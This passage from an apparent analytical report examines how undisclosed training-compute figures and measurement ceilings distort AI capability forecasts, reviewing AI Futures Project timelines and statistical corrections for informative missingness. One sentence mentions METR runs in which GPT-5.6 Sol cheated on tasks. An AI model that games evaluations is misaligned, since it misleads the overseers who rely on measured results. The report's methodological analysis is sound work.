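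The missing values matter even more for the higher threshold. In April 2025, two public models had estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. The count could be anywhere from two to ten, depending on how many of the eight models without an estimate also passed that level. This range covers most of the forecast interval for the end of the year, which was 3 to 11. GPT-4.5 could also fall on either side of the threshold, depending on which of Epoch's estimates is right.

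The forecasts for 2026 will be even harder to score. No closed 2026 model in Costa's sample has a compute estimate, so a count based on numerical estimates will probably be too low. Kumar and Manning also forecast a median of two models above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of the year, with an interval from zero to five. Grok 4 is still the largest run with a public estimate, at half that level. The forecast would be consistent with a public count of zero, and also with five models above the threshold whose compute is undisclosed.

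### Forecasts anchored on time horizons

METR's time horizons became unreliable for the strongest models in 2026, which affected forecasts that relied on them. A prominent example is the forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", meaning that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasting model originally used time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to reach that point.

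In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had estimated that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo now shortened to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5.

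Part of this revision came from a change in measurement. The forecasters cited their switch to version 1.1 of METR's series, which showed a faster trend, as one of their reasons. Costa's comparison of the two versions implies that the new scale alone would shorten a 5.5-month doubling time to about 4.5 months. That difference could account for all of Lifland's revision and about two-thirds of Kokotajlo's. This is a rough estimate, because Costa's interval is wide and the forecasters also cited new models that continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

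Other forecasters also combined the measurements with their own impressions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* cites a large jump in METR's results at the start of 2026 but calls the measurement unreliable. It also relies on demonstrations of AI systems completing very large software tasks. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), whose writer works at METR, said about a month after making its forecasts for 2026 that the ones for software engineering were already much too conservative.

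### The move to coding uplift and revenue

Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and the leading developer's revenue to its model. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. The forecasters gave uplift the most weight but still used time horizons.

They objected that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how far the trend will accelerate. They did not give METR's measurement ceiling as a reason, and they listed being easier to measure as the main advantage of time horizons over uplift. A reply in the LessWrong comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), apparently from the project, had already suggested that a solid uplift trend would be significantly better evidence than METR's.

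The simplest version of the new method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. The time until an Automated Coder arrives is then

D · log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)),

where u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists and D is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median values are 2, 20 and five months. The table shows how much the answer changes with other values that he discusses.

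| Current uplift | Time to reach 20×, if D is 5 months | Time to reach 20×, if D is 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04× (roughly a lower bound, from a METR study) | 44 months | 31 months |
| 2× (Kokotajlo's median) | 21 months | 15 months |
| 4× (Anthropic staff survey) | 13 months | 9 months |

The METR study also has a selection effect. People who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, so METR thought its results were too low. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic employees. One, on a model from September 2025, found a median uplift of 1.25 among heavy users of the company's coding tool. The other found a geometric mean of 4 for Claude Mythos Preview seven months later. This implies a doubling time of about two months, which the forecasters lengthened to 3.5 because Mythos was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo points out that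 a constant tendency to exaggerate would not change the doubling time, but the two surveys used different averages and may have covered different groups of staff.

Later poll results show how fragile this series is. In October, Anthropic employees reported a 12-fold productivity gain, which METR considered very weak evidence. If that figure measured coding uplift, the formula would put an Automated Coder only four months away at Kokotajlo's doubling time.

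The change of measure also means that the forecast's data could be cut off for a different reason. METR, an outside evaluator, lacks tasks for the strongest models, whereas Anthropic decides whether to survey its own staff and whether to publish the answers. Revenue data is less likely to be cut off, because a listed company must keep reporting it, but revenue is only indirectly linked to coding ability. The AI Futures Project found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capability index, though revenue also depends on how much compute a company devotes to customers and on its profit margins.

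All three measures gave similar arrival dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the parameters and ran them through one model. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift values.

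### How a question resolves when the figure is secret

A forecasting question needs a source to decide the answer. One example, based on Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP, is how many released models will exceed that level by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's data is the natural source, since Kumar and Manning compared their results with that data.

If the question counts only models with numerical estimates, a model without one is treated as below the threshold. If it accepts Epoch's judgement that a model is probably above the threshold, the answer depends on how cautious Epoch's staff are. Epoch may also revise its estimates, so the same question could resolve differently a year later.

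Another problem arises when the estimate depends partly on the trend. Epoch's speculative value for Claude Opus 4, for example, would count towards the total and make a forecast based on past growth look more accurate, even though nobody had measured the run.

The resolution rule also changes what probability a forecaster should give. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a developer will release a model above 10²⁷ FLOP by a certain date and, if one does, a 50% chance that outsiders will be able to confirm it. If an unconfirmed model counts as "no", the right forecast is 40%. A reader who takes that as the chance of such a release will underestimate it by half.

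Cancelling the question when no figure appears does not solve this. Suppose developers disclose enough to settle the question in 30% of cases where a run exceeds the threshold and in 60% of cases where none does. Among the questions that resolve, the answer will be "yes" only 67% of the time, although the true probability is still 80%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would look overconfident because the cutoff depends on the outcome.

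Questions about time horizons can fail in the same way. A question on whether METR would measure a horizon above 24 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol would resolve "no" under METR's standard rule and "yes" if METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated. If METR had decided not to publish an estimate, the question would have had to resolve without one.

When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it did not evaluate the prediction for the compute budget of the largest Chinese AI company because it had too little data on the current value. It said it had no great sense of China's actual overall share of compute, but judged that the predicted 12% still seemed reasonable.

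### What past errors reveal about cutoff bias

In April, the AI Futures Project used a figure of roughly 65% for the pace of events relative to *AI 2027*. Its later update put the pace at 70% to 90%. Between the two, the project removed some older predictions about benchmarks and compute and changed how it graded AI's effect on research speed. The higher figure may partly reflect these changes.

Good scores can also hide a cutoff bias, because the missing values affect both the forecast and the record used to judge it. If developers always withhold the larger half of their runs, the published values can be too low by the same factor every year. A forecaster who extends the published trend will then predict future published values correctly but underestimate the actual runs by that factor. Scoring more forecasts against published values would not reveal the error.

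Large misses are more informative, but a miss alone is not enough to tell whether growth changed, different developers entered the sample or the final figures were wrong. Analysts could separate these causes fairly well for *AI and compute* because developers had published enough information for Sevilla and colleagues to refit the same period with other models. An equivalent comparison for forecasts of closed models in 2026 would require the compute figures that developers now withhold.

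## Tests and corrections for an informative cutoff

Without those figures, analysts can look for signs of an informative cutoff in the published values or model the decision to disclose. They can also calculate how far the hidden values would have to depart from the old trend to overturn a forecast. Tests on the published values require the fewest assumptions but reveal the least about the hidden values.

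### Comparing developers before the cutoff

The simplest test compares developers that later stopped publishing with those that continued, using only the years in which both published. The analyst fits

y = a + d·G + (b + e·G)·t,

where y is log₁₀ compute, t is time in years, and G is 1 for developers that later stopped and 0 for the rest. The coefficient d measures the difference in level at t = 0, and e measures the difference in growth. In the invented series, the developer that stops uses ten times as much compute as the other and grows at the same rate, so d is 1.0 and e is 0. A difference in level means that the analyst should give each developer its own intercept. A difference in growth is more serious, because even with separate intercepts, a common slope will drift towards the growth rate of the developers that remain.

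With few developers, this test has little power. Suppose each of the two developers publishes five yearly values before the cutoff, with a scatter of 0.2 orders of magnitude. The estimate of e then has a standard error of 0.2 × √(1/10 + 1/10), or 0.09. The test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it is at least about 0.30, the gap between fourfold and eightfold yearly growth. With one developer in each group, the analyst also can't tell whether a difference is connected to disclosure or to something else about the two companies.

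Even a large sample would not reveal a change that began after the cutoff. If a developer stops publishing because its next run is unusually large, its earlier values may look ordinary.

### Predicting who discloses

A second test uses a logistic regression to predict disclosure:

logit P(published) = α + β₁·date + β₂·closed + β₃·previous value.

If β₃ differs from zero, a developer's earlier figures help predict whether it discloses later ones. An analyst can account for this by keeping the earlier figures in the model. Even if β₃ is zero, disclosure may still depend on the current, hidden value.

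For AI, such a test could establish that compute values are not missing completely at random, at least within Costa's selected sample. All 19 missing values belong to closed models. If the gaps had fallen at random among the 62 systems, the chance of this would be about one in two billion. Because no open-weight model lacks a value, however, the regression has no finite best estimate of β₂. The analyst could fit the closed models alone, but only eight of them have a compute value, too few to separate the effects of date, developer and earlier figures.

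Costa relates disclosure to access type, developer practice and time. Outsiders can observe all three, so the values could be missing at random once the analyst accounts for these factors. His judgement that the gaps are unlikely to be ignorable therefore also needs a reason to think that the hidden values themselves influence whether developers disclose them.

### Little's test

In 1988 the statistician Roderick Little published a general test of whether values are missing completely at random. Li (2018), in *Little's Test of Missing Completely at Random*, explains the method. The analyst groups cases by which variables they lack and compares each group's averages with averages estimated from the whole dataset. The test statistic is

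d² = Σⱼ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ)ᵀ Σ̂ⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μ̂ⱼ),

where nⱼ is the number of cases in group j, ȳⱼ is the group's average on the variables it has, and μ̂ⱼ and Σ̂ⱼ are the overall estimates of the means and covariances for those variables. If the values are missing completely at random, d² approximately follows a chi-square distribution.

Costa's systems form three such groups: some have only a compute estimate, some have only a METR time horizon, and seven have both. The test would check whether the seven have typical compute and typical horizons. It would probably reject randomness just because the seven cluster in time and both measures rise over the years. Li describes an extension that accounts for known factors such as date, but each added factor uses up some of the information in a small sample.

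Li simulated two correlated variables, one always observed and the other missing in half of the cases. The table shows how often the standard test, and a version that also compares the groups' variances, rejected randomness at the 5% level.

| What decides whether a value is missing | Standard test, 100 cases | Standard test, 1,000 cases | With variances, 100 cases | With variances, 1,000 cases |
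|---|---|---|---|---|
| The visible variable | 18% | 85% | 18% | 78% |
| The hidden value itself, unevenly | 36% | 99.9% | 29% | 99.8% |
| The hidden value itself, with both extremes hidden | 5% | 5% | 26% | 99.6% |

When both extremes disappear, the averages stay the same, so the standard test rejects no more often than it would by chance. Some disclosure models predict that firms will withhold both extremes. The variance version of the test can detect this, but it is unreliable in small datasets with many patterns of gaps. In another simulation by Li, with 100 cases and seven patterns, it raised a false alarm 21% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *Testing MCAR via covariances* (2025) found that, in simulations with 100 cases, the standard test loses power as the number of variables grows.

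Rejecting the hypothesis that data are missing completely at random does not show whether the gaps depend on observed or unobserved values, since either kind of dependence can lead to rejection. Li points out that testing whether data are missing at random is generally impossible, because the test would need the missing data.

### Heckman's two equations

Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a well-known article in 1979, treated selection bias as a problem of an omitted variable. His method uses one equation for disclosure and another for the quantity of interest. For training compute they could be

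s = 1 if γ₀ + γ₁t + γ₂z + u > 0, and 0 otherwise;

y = a + bt + ε, visible only if s = 1.

Here z is a variable that affects disclosure but not compute, and u and ε are normally distributed errors with correlation ρ. If developers tend to hide unusually large runs, ρ is negative.

In the first step, the analyst fits the disclosure equation to all known models, whether or not their compute is public. This gives each published model an inverse Mills ratio λ, the correction term introduced earlier, which is larger when disclosure was less likely. In the second step, the analyst fits

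y = a + bt + ρσλ + error

to the published values, where σ is the standard deviation of ε. The coefficient b is then the corrected growth rate. The first step requires a list of the models without published compute, so it cannot allow for models that their developers never mentioned.

Without z, the estimated chance of disclosure depends only on the date, so λ does too. Suppose this chance falls from 98% to 7% over eight years, and the same number of values becomes public each year. The correlation between λ and time is then 0.98, and adding λ to the regression makes the standard error of b about five times larger. With this regression, we can barely distinguish slower growth from stronger selection.

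An analyst who has no suitable z can instead fix ρ at several values and report the result for each, which at least makes clear that ρ is unknown. In the same example, with σ at 0.5, a visible slope of 0.50 would imply a true slope of 0.62 if ρ were −0.9 and 0.38 if it were +0.9.

Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the method with neural networks on simulated data in which ρ was 0.9 and σ was 0.5, and measured the average error in the range where values rarely became visible. With a variable that affected only disclosure, the two-step correction had an error of 0.002. Without such a variable, its error was 0.78, and fitting both equations together gave an error of 0.58. The joint fit's 90% intervals still covered the truth 85% of the time, but this was because its estimates varied so much that the intervals were very wide, so the good coverage did not show that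 the correction had worked. Howe also gave extra weight to values that had been unlikely to appear, using their exact probabilities. This standard remedy works when data are missing at random, but here it left an error of 0.68.

Howe then applied the method to Papers with Code, a public archive of AI benchmark results where researchers had reported scores on some datasets and not others. He had no variable that affected only reporting. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of ρ went to its limit of plus or minus 1, a common sign that the data cannot determine it. The other estimates differed in sign, with +0.87 for one pair of image-recognition datasets and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe presents this as a caution about the method, and it shows that a large public record of AI results does not remove the problem.

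The same weakness appears in older fields such as criminology, where *Is the Magic Still There* found that researchers had often misapplied the correction. It lists overlap between λ and the other variables among the common problems. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, recommends checking for this overlap first. Where it is severe, he considers ordinary regression on the visible cases the most robust of the simple methods. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that a suitable z is often impossible to find and proposes models that don't need one if at least one explanatory variable is continuous. Release date would qualify, but having few developers in a dataset makes it hard to check the models' other assumptions.

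The correction also fails when a developer abruptly changes its disclosure policy. In the invented series, the larger developer publishes everything up to year 4 and nothing afterwards, so the date predicts its disclosure perfectly. The fitted probability of disclosure approaches 1 for every published value, and λ approaches zero. The correction then disappears, and the method returns a slope of 0.6 whether the hidden growth was 0.3 or 0.9.

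### When the limit is known

Tobit, a method named after the economist James Tobin, applies when values disappear beyond a known limit. Each published value contributes its probability density to the fit, as in ordinary regression. Each hidden value contributes the probability of lying beyond the limit c,

1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/σ).

The share of hidden models can then help estimate the trend. In the earlier example of a developer that never published runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, only 12% of its models were visible in year 6. In a normal distribution, 12% of values lie more than 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Since σ is 0.5 in log₁₀ units, the mean must be 0.6 above the limit of 25, or 25.6, which matches the true mean.

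The calculation fails if the developer withheld figures for some other reason. Suppose the true mean was 25.0 and a general policy hid 88% of the models regardless of size. The calculation would still give 25.6, an overestimate by a factor of four. A published value above the limit would reveal the mistake, but if only one model a year remained visible, there would be an even chance that its value fell below the limit and the mistake would go unnoticed.

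No AI developer is known to follow a size limit for publishing compute, so Tobit is better suited to measurement ceilings. A forecaster could enter a model beyond METR's reliable range as "above 16 hours" instead of leaving it out or using an unstable estimate. The method would still assume normal errors and a growth curve that keeps its shape above the ceiling.

### Modelling the series and the dropout together

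Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a trial. A joint model links each patient's measurements to the time at which the patient drops out. *Modelling variable dropout in randomised controlled trials with longitudinal outcomes* sets out the standard version, which in simplified form for AI developers would be

yᵢ(t) = a + bt + (U₀ᵢ + U₁ᵢt) + error,

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(γ(U₀ᵢ + U₁ᵢt)).

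U₀ᵢ and U₁ᵢ are the amounts by which developer i differs from the average in level and growth. Its rate of stopping at time t is hᵢ(t), and h₀(t) is the rate for an average developer. If γ is 0.7, a developer that uses ten times the average compute for its date is about twice as likely to stop at any moment. The estimate of average growth would then rise to account for the large developers that had stopped.

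The precision of γ depends mainly on how many developers have stopped. If five had stopped, and developers' levels had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the standard error would be about 1/√5, or 0.45. An estimate of 0.7 would then have a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.58, so a developer ten times larger than average could be anywhere from slightly less likely to stop than an average one to almost five times as likely. If some developers stopped because others had, the five dropouts would provide less evidence than this calculation assumes.

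*A sensitivity analysis approach for informative dropout using shared parameter models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2019) notes that the standard model assumes measurements and dropout time are unrelated once the analyst accounts for each unit's level and growth, and that the data cannot verify this. Under that assumption, the model does not cover a developer that grows normally for years and then stops publishing because of one exceptional run.

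Diggle and Kenward (1994) proposed an alternative model in which the chance of dropout can depend on the current, unseen value. But *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) reports that one or a few cases can determine what such a model implies about why data are missing. In its example on orthodontic growth, four children were very influential. In AI data, a single developer could have that much influence.

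A wrong dropout model can also distort results without any visible sign. *Bayesian modeling longitudinal dyadic data with nonignorable dropout* (2012) tried a correct and an incorrect dropout model on simulated data, and the incorrect one gave biased estimates and poor coverage. The paper notes that observed data alone cannot show which dropout model is wrong, and suggests that researchers vary the model to see how much the results change.

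### Choosing the hidden growth openly

Pattern-mixture models make the unverifiable assumption explicit. *Sensitivity Analyses for Missing in Repeatedly Measured Outcome Data* divides the problem into three parts:

f(hidden, published, pattern) = f(hidden | published, pattern) × f(published | pattern) × f(pattern).

An analyst can estimate the last two terms from the data, but the first has to come from outside the data. A tutorial, *Sensitivity Analysis for Not-at-Random Missing Data in Trial-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, specifies it as an offset or a scale factor, for example by assuming that patients who left the trial had a quality of life 10% lower than similar patients who stayed. On a logarithmic scale, the scale factor becomes an offset.

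A trend needs assumptions about both level and growth. *Pattern Mixture Sensitivity Analyses via Multiple Imputations for Non‐Ignorable Dropout* makes a similar allowance in research on ageing, where people who leave a study early may have worse memory and also lose it faster. For the invented larger developer, last seen at 24.4 in year 4, a value after the cutoff is

y(t) = 24.4 + J + g·(t − 4),

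where J is a one-off jump after the cutoff and g is average hidden growth. The table assumes that J is zero and tests the claim that compute will exceed 10²⁶·⁵ FLOP by year 9.

| Hidden growth, orders of magnitude a year | Yearly factor | Log compute in year 9 | Claim that it exceeds 26.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.0× | 25.9 | False |
| 0.42 | 2.6× | 26.5 | Break-even |
| 0.60 (old trend) | 4.0× | 27.4 | True |
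| 0.90 | 7.9× | 28.9 | True |

The claim fails if hidden growth averages less than 0.42 orders of magnitude a year, 30% below the old rate. This break-even rate rises to 0.48 if the first hidden run was half as large as the trend implied (J = −0.3), and falls to 0.36 if it was twice as large.

A forecaster can now judge whether a 30% slowdown is plausible without knowing why the developer stopped disclosing data. Such a slowdown seems plausible, because growth among large-scale systems fell by about two-thirds after 2017 in the data that Sevilla and colleagues collected. A forecast that such a modest slowdown would overturn therefore deserves little confidence.

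In medical trials, researchers sometimes ask experts for a plausible range of the missing values, as *Development of a practical approach to expert elicitation for randomised controlled trials* describes for patients' quality of life. AI forecasters could do the same, though experts who base their views on the public trend would mostly repeat it. Estimates from chip supply or electrical power would be more independent of that trend.

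### Bounds without a preferred value

The economist Charles Manski developed methods that report a range and do not choose a most likely value within it. Suppose a share P of benchmark scores is public, with an average of ȳ, and that every score must lie between L and H. The average of all the scores then lies between

P·ȳ + (1 − P)·L and P·ȳ + (1 − P)·H.

If 70% of scores are public and those scores average 70 out of 100, the overall average is between 49 and 79. These worst-case bounds hold whatever the reason for the gaps. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that the statistician William Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers but gave them up because they were often so wide. The book also notes that they don't work for quantities without limits. Log compute has no natural maximum, so a useful bound requires assuming a limit on growth.

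If hidden growth is between 0.3 and 0.9 per year, the invented developer's value in year 9 is between 25.9 and 28.9. The range widens by 0.6 for each year without disclosure, reaching 3.0, or a factor of 1,000, after five years. It includes values above and below 26.5, so under these limits the published data cannot settle the 26.5 claim.

Milder assumptions can narrow such ranges. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* sets out limits on the difference between visible and hidden averages (2025),

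δ₀ ≤ E(y | visible) − E(y | hidden) ≤ δ₁.

In the example with a publication limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, half of the developer's models were visible in year 5, and their compute averaged 24.60 in log₁₀ FLOP. If the analyst assumes that the hidden models' average was between zero and one order of magnitude higher, the overall average lies between 24.60 and 25.10, a range that contains the true value of 25.0.

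Analysts can combine several limits of this kind, including limits on change over time. According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), if no value satisfies all of them, at least one assumption must be wrong. Suppose an analyst believes that the invented developer's compute grew by at least 0.5 a year, reaching at least 26.9 by year 9, but also that its known chips could not have supported a run above 26.7. The analyst can tell that at least one of these beliefs is wrong without seeing the hidden figure.

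Economists applied similar bounds to infection rates early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when health services had tested only a small and unrepresentative part of the population. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) found that assuming stronger limits on how selective testing was gave much tighter but less credible bounds. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) argued that better data would be a more satisfactory remedy than stronger assumptions. Better data would also help with the invented series. If the developer published a value of 26.2 for year 7, the range for year 9 would shrink to between 26.8 and 28.0, and the claim that it exceeds 26.5 would hold across the whole range.

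### Backtests with artificial cutoffs

An analyst can also take a series with no gaps, hide part of it and measure the damage. The procedure is as follows.

1. Choose a complete series, such as the compute of open-weight models, and a later period to forecast.
2. Fix the fitting method, the forecast target and the measure of error before looking at any results.
3. Write down several disclosure rules. For example, developers might stop at random, stop on a common date, hide their largest runs or hide their weakest results.
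4. Remove all values from the later period, and then apply one rule to the earlier values.
5. Refit the trend, make the forecast, and record the errors in the slope and the forecast and whether the interval contains the true value.
6. Repeat this many times for each rule, with different start dates and random draws.
7. Run the same forecasts with nothing hidden in the earlier period. Compare the two sets of errors, because some forecasts would have failed even with full disclosure.
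8. Repeat the exercise with each correction, including under rules that the correction does not assume.

The table applies four rules to the invented larger developer, again with many models a year and a standard deviation of 0.5. In each case the analyst fits a line through each year's average published value. The true slope is 0.60 and the true value in year 9 is 27.4.

| Disclosure rule, years 0 to 7 | Average fitted slope | Average error in the year-9 forecast |
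|---|---|---|
| Half of the models hidden at random | 0.60 | None |
| Nothing published after year 4 | 0.60 | None, but a wider interval |
| Runs above 10²⁵ FLOP hidden | 0.42 | 21 times too low |
| Values below the trend hidden from year 5 | 0.67 | 3.5 times too high |

The random and blanket rules do no harm on average only because growth in this series never changes, which real data cannot guarantee.

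Published backtests on AI data cover parts of this procedure. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) split its models into four groups by release date, fitted each forecasting model to the earlier groups and tested it on the next. Across six benchmarks, the typical error was 0.146 for forecasts based on release date, 0.102 for those based on training compute and 0.068 for those based on a measure derived from other benchmark scores. Losing compute figures therefore makes forecasts less accurate if forecasters fall back on release dates, even if the gaps are random. But the study withheld models by release date and did not simulate developers choosing what to publish.

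METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows how much the choice of period can matter. Time horizons doubled every 207 days over 2019 to 2025, but about every three months when METR used only models from 2024. METR considered extrapolation from such short periods unreliable. In this example METR removed the start of the series, whereas a developer that stops disclosing removes the end.

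Other researchers have hidden benchmark scores to see how well they can recover them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying factors account for most of the variation in its table of public scores. It also warns that popular models and benchmarks are over-represented, which violates an assumption behind the standard guarantees for filling in such tables. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) tests recovery on scores that it hides, since nobody knows the true values of scores that were already missing. Its results show how well the method recovers scores that somebody measured, but developers may avoid measuring or reporting the ones that would look unusual.

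*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) is the closest work on several kinds of missing data. It removes simulated test answers so that they are missing completely at random, at random or not at random, using rules that represent technical faults, difficulty with specialised questions and safety refusals. It estimates ability, not growth over time. None of these studies applies several disclosure rules to a complete AI series and then refits the trend.

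Costa asks forecasters to state their model of the missing data and to fix a backtest protocol in advance. The open-weight systems he proposes using would allow a test on compute, but not on the link between compute and time horizons. Developers of open-weight systems may also grow at different rates from developers that keep their figures secret. A backtest cannot identify the disclosure rule followed by a developer that withholds its figures.

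| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison before the cutoff | Earlier differences persist | Several developers that stopped and several that continued | Misses changes after the cutoff |
| Disclosure regression | Visible factors explain silence | Earlier values and dates of silence | Misses dependence on the hidden value |
| Little's test | Roughly normal data | Several measures for many models | Cannot show why values are missing |
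| Heckman correction | Normal errors, and a variable that affects only disclosure | A list of all models, including silent ones | Unstable without that variable |
| Tobit | A known limit decides what is hidden | The limit and a count of hidden values | Misreads a general policy as high values |
| Joint model | Long-run level and growth explain dropout | Repeated values and many dropouts | One developer can decide the result |
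| Pattern-mixture model | The analyst's range for hidden growth | The published series and outside evidence | The range may be wrong |
| Manski bounds | Limits on scores or growth | The published series and credible limits | Often too wide to settle a forecast |
| Artificial cutoff | The complete series resembles the hidden one | A series without gaps | The real rule may not be among those tested |

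## Whether the cause of a cutoff can be separated from the trend

An analyst generally cannot determine the cause of a cutoff by testing whether a model in which developers hide unusual runs fits better than one in which they don't. In *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved that every model in which the gaps depend on hidden values has a counterpart in which they depend only on published values, and that both fit the published data equally well.

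### How the equal-fit result works

Let yₒ be the published values, yₘ the hidden ones and r the pattern of gaps. The analyst first fits a model in which r depends on yₘ, and then rewrites the fitted model as

f(yₒ, yₘ, r) = f(yₒ | r) · f(r) · f(yₘ | yₒ, r).

The first two factors describe what outsiders can see. The last describes the hidden values for a given pattern of gaps, and it comes entirely from the model's assumptions. In the third step, the analyst replaces it with a distribution h(yₘ | yₒ) that is the same for every pattern. The pattern of gaps then adds no information about the hidden values beyond what the published values provide, so the data are missing at random. The final step is to show that exactly one such replacement exists.

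The fit stays the same because the likelihood of the published data sums over all possible hidden values. Any probability distribution for those values sums to one, so the last factor drops out whichever version the analyst uses.

In an invented example of this result, twenty developers publish similar training runs. A year later, nine report fast growth, three report slow growth and eight say nothing. In the first model, all eight silent developers grew slowly. In its counterpart, they split in the same proportions as the twelve that reported, which gives 8 × 9/12 = 6 fast and 2 slow.

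| | Silence depends on hidden growth | Missing-at-random counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that grew fast | 9 | 15 |
| Developers that grew slowly | 11 | 5 |
| Chance that a fast grower publishes | 100% | 60% |
| Chance that a slow grower publishes | 27% | 60% |
| Expected public record | 9 fast, 3 slow, 8 silent | 9 fast, 3 slow, 8 silent |

A sample of 20,000 developers with the same proportions would not help, because both models would still predict the same public record.

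When developers drop out of a series over time, the corresponding method fills in each one's missing values with later data from developers that had the same history and kept publishing. This only works if such developers exist. If all the leading developers stopped at once, the analyst would have to take the hidden values from an assumed growth curve.

### What the result leaves open

The result does not show that data are missing at random or that the two models are equally believable. The models make different predictions about the hidden values, and an analyst may have good reasons from outside the data to prefer one. The counterpart usually has no standard mathematical form, which can make it awkward to use.

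Analysts can still test whether a cutoff depends on the hidden values within a family of models, such as Heckman's, which assumes normally distributed errors. But Molenberghs and colleagues stress that the conclusion holds only if that family is correct. A significant result could mean that developers hide unusual runs, or just that the errors are not normal.

The paper's example is a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before a plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Staying at home counted as a "no" vote, so the government needed to know how many people both favoured independence and planned to attend. Of 2,074 respondents, 1,439 answered yes to both questions, but many others answered "don't know" to at least one. The "yes" share is 69.4% if every uncertain case counts as a "no" and 90.4% if every one counts as a "yes".

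Nine models of the missing answers gave estimates from 74.1% to 89.2%. Four of the nine fitted the observed answers perfectly, and the missing-at-random counterparts of those four all gave 89.2%. The plebiscite result was 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using a missing-at-random model as the main analysis. That may be sensible for a survey in which undecided people had little reason to hide their views, but AI developers often have a reason to hide their figures. The plebiscite could help choose between the models because it supplied information that the survey lacked.

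### Two accounts of one silent developer

Such information would have to distinguish between two accounts of the invented larger developer, which stopped publishing after its log₁₀ compute reached 24.4 in year 4. In one account, it stopped because of a company policy, and growth continued at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. In the other, growth fell to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, and the developer stopped publishing to hide the slowdown.

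Suppose 30% of companies adopt such a policy in the first account, while in the second, growth slows at 30% of companies and they all hide it. Five published values followed by no further disclosure are then equally probable under both accounts. Yet log compute in year 9 is 27.4 in the first account and 25.4 in the second, a hundredfold difference in compute. If the smaller developer keeps publishing and growing at 0.6, the missing-at-random counterpart of the second account resembles the first, but that does not make the first account true.

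An outside estimate for year 7 could separate them, since the two values are 26.2 and 25.0. If the estimate has standard error s and lands exactly on one of these values, it favours that account by odds of

exp(1.2² / 2s²).

Epoch AI's three confidence grades correspond to standard errors of roughly 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Quality of the year-7 estimate | Standard error | Odds if it lands on one account's value | Chance that it lies closer to the wrong account |
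|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.3 | About 3,000 to 1 | 2% |
| Likely | 0.6 | About 7 to 1 | 16% |
| Speculative | 0.9 | About 2.4 to 1 | 25% |

A single good estimate would therefore be enough to decide between these two accounts, but one only as good as Epoch's for GPT-4 would barely help. The calculation also assumes that the estimate doesn't rely on the old trend. If it did, it would be near 26.2 whichever account was correct. Even a reliable value of 26.2 would not show whether growth slowed after year 7.

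### What the law requires developers to report

Laws could require developers to provide such information even if they wouldn't volunteer it. The main rules differ in what developers must report and who can see it.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Training compute and training time, among other details | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
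| EU AI Act, notification | That a model has reached 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Partly, through a list of models |
| EU AI Act, training-data summary | A summary of the training data | Everyone | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Safety framework, a report on each new frontier model, and risks from internal use | Everyone, except that the state receives the internal-use assessments | Mostly |
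| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework and safety incidents | Everyone for the framework, the state for incidents | Partly |
| US securities law, on a stock-market listing | Audited company accounts | Everyone | Yes |

Only the EU requires developers to give the compute figure itself, in their technical documentation, and they do not have to publish it. California's law applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, so if a developer reports that a model falls under the law, outsiders learn that its compute is above that threshold. The law does not make developers publish the actual number.

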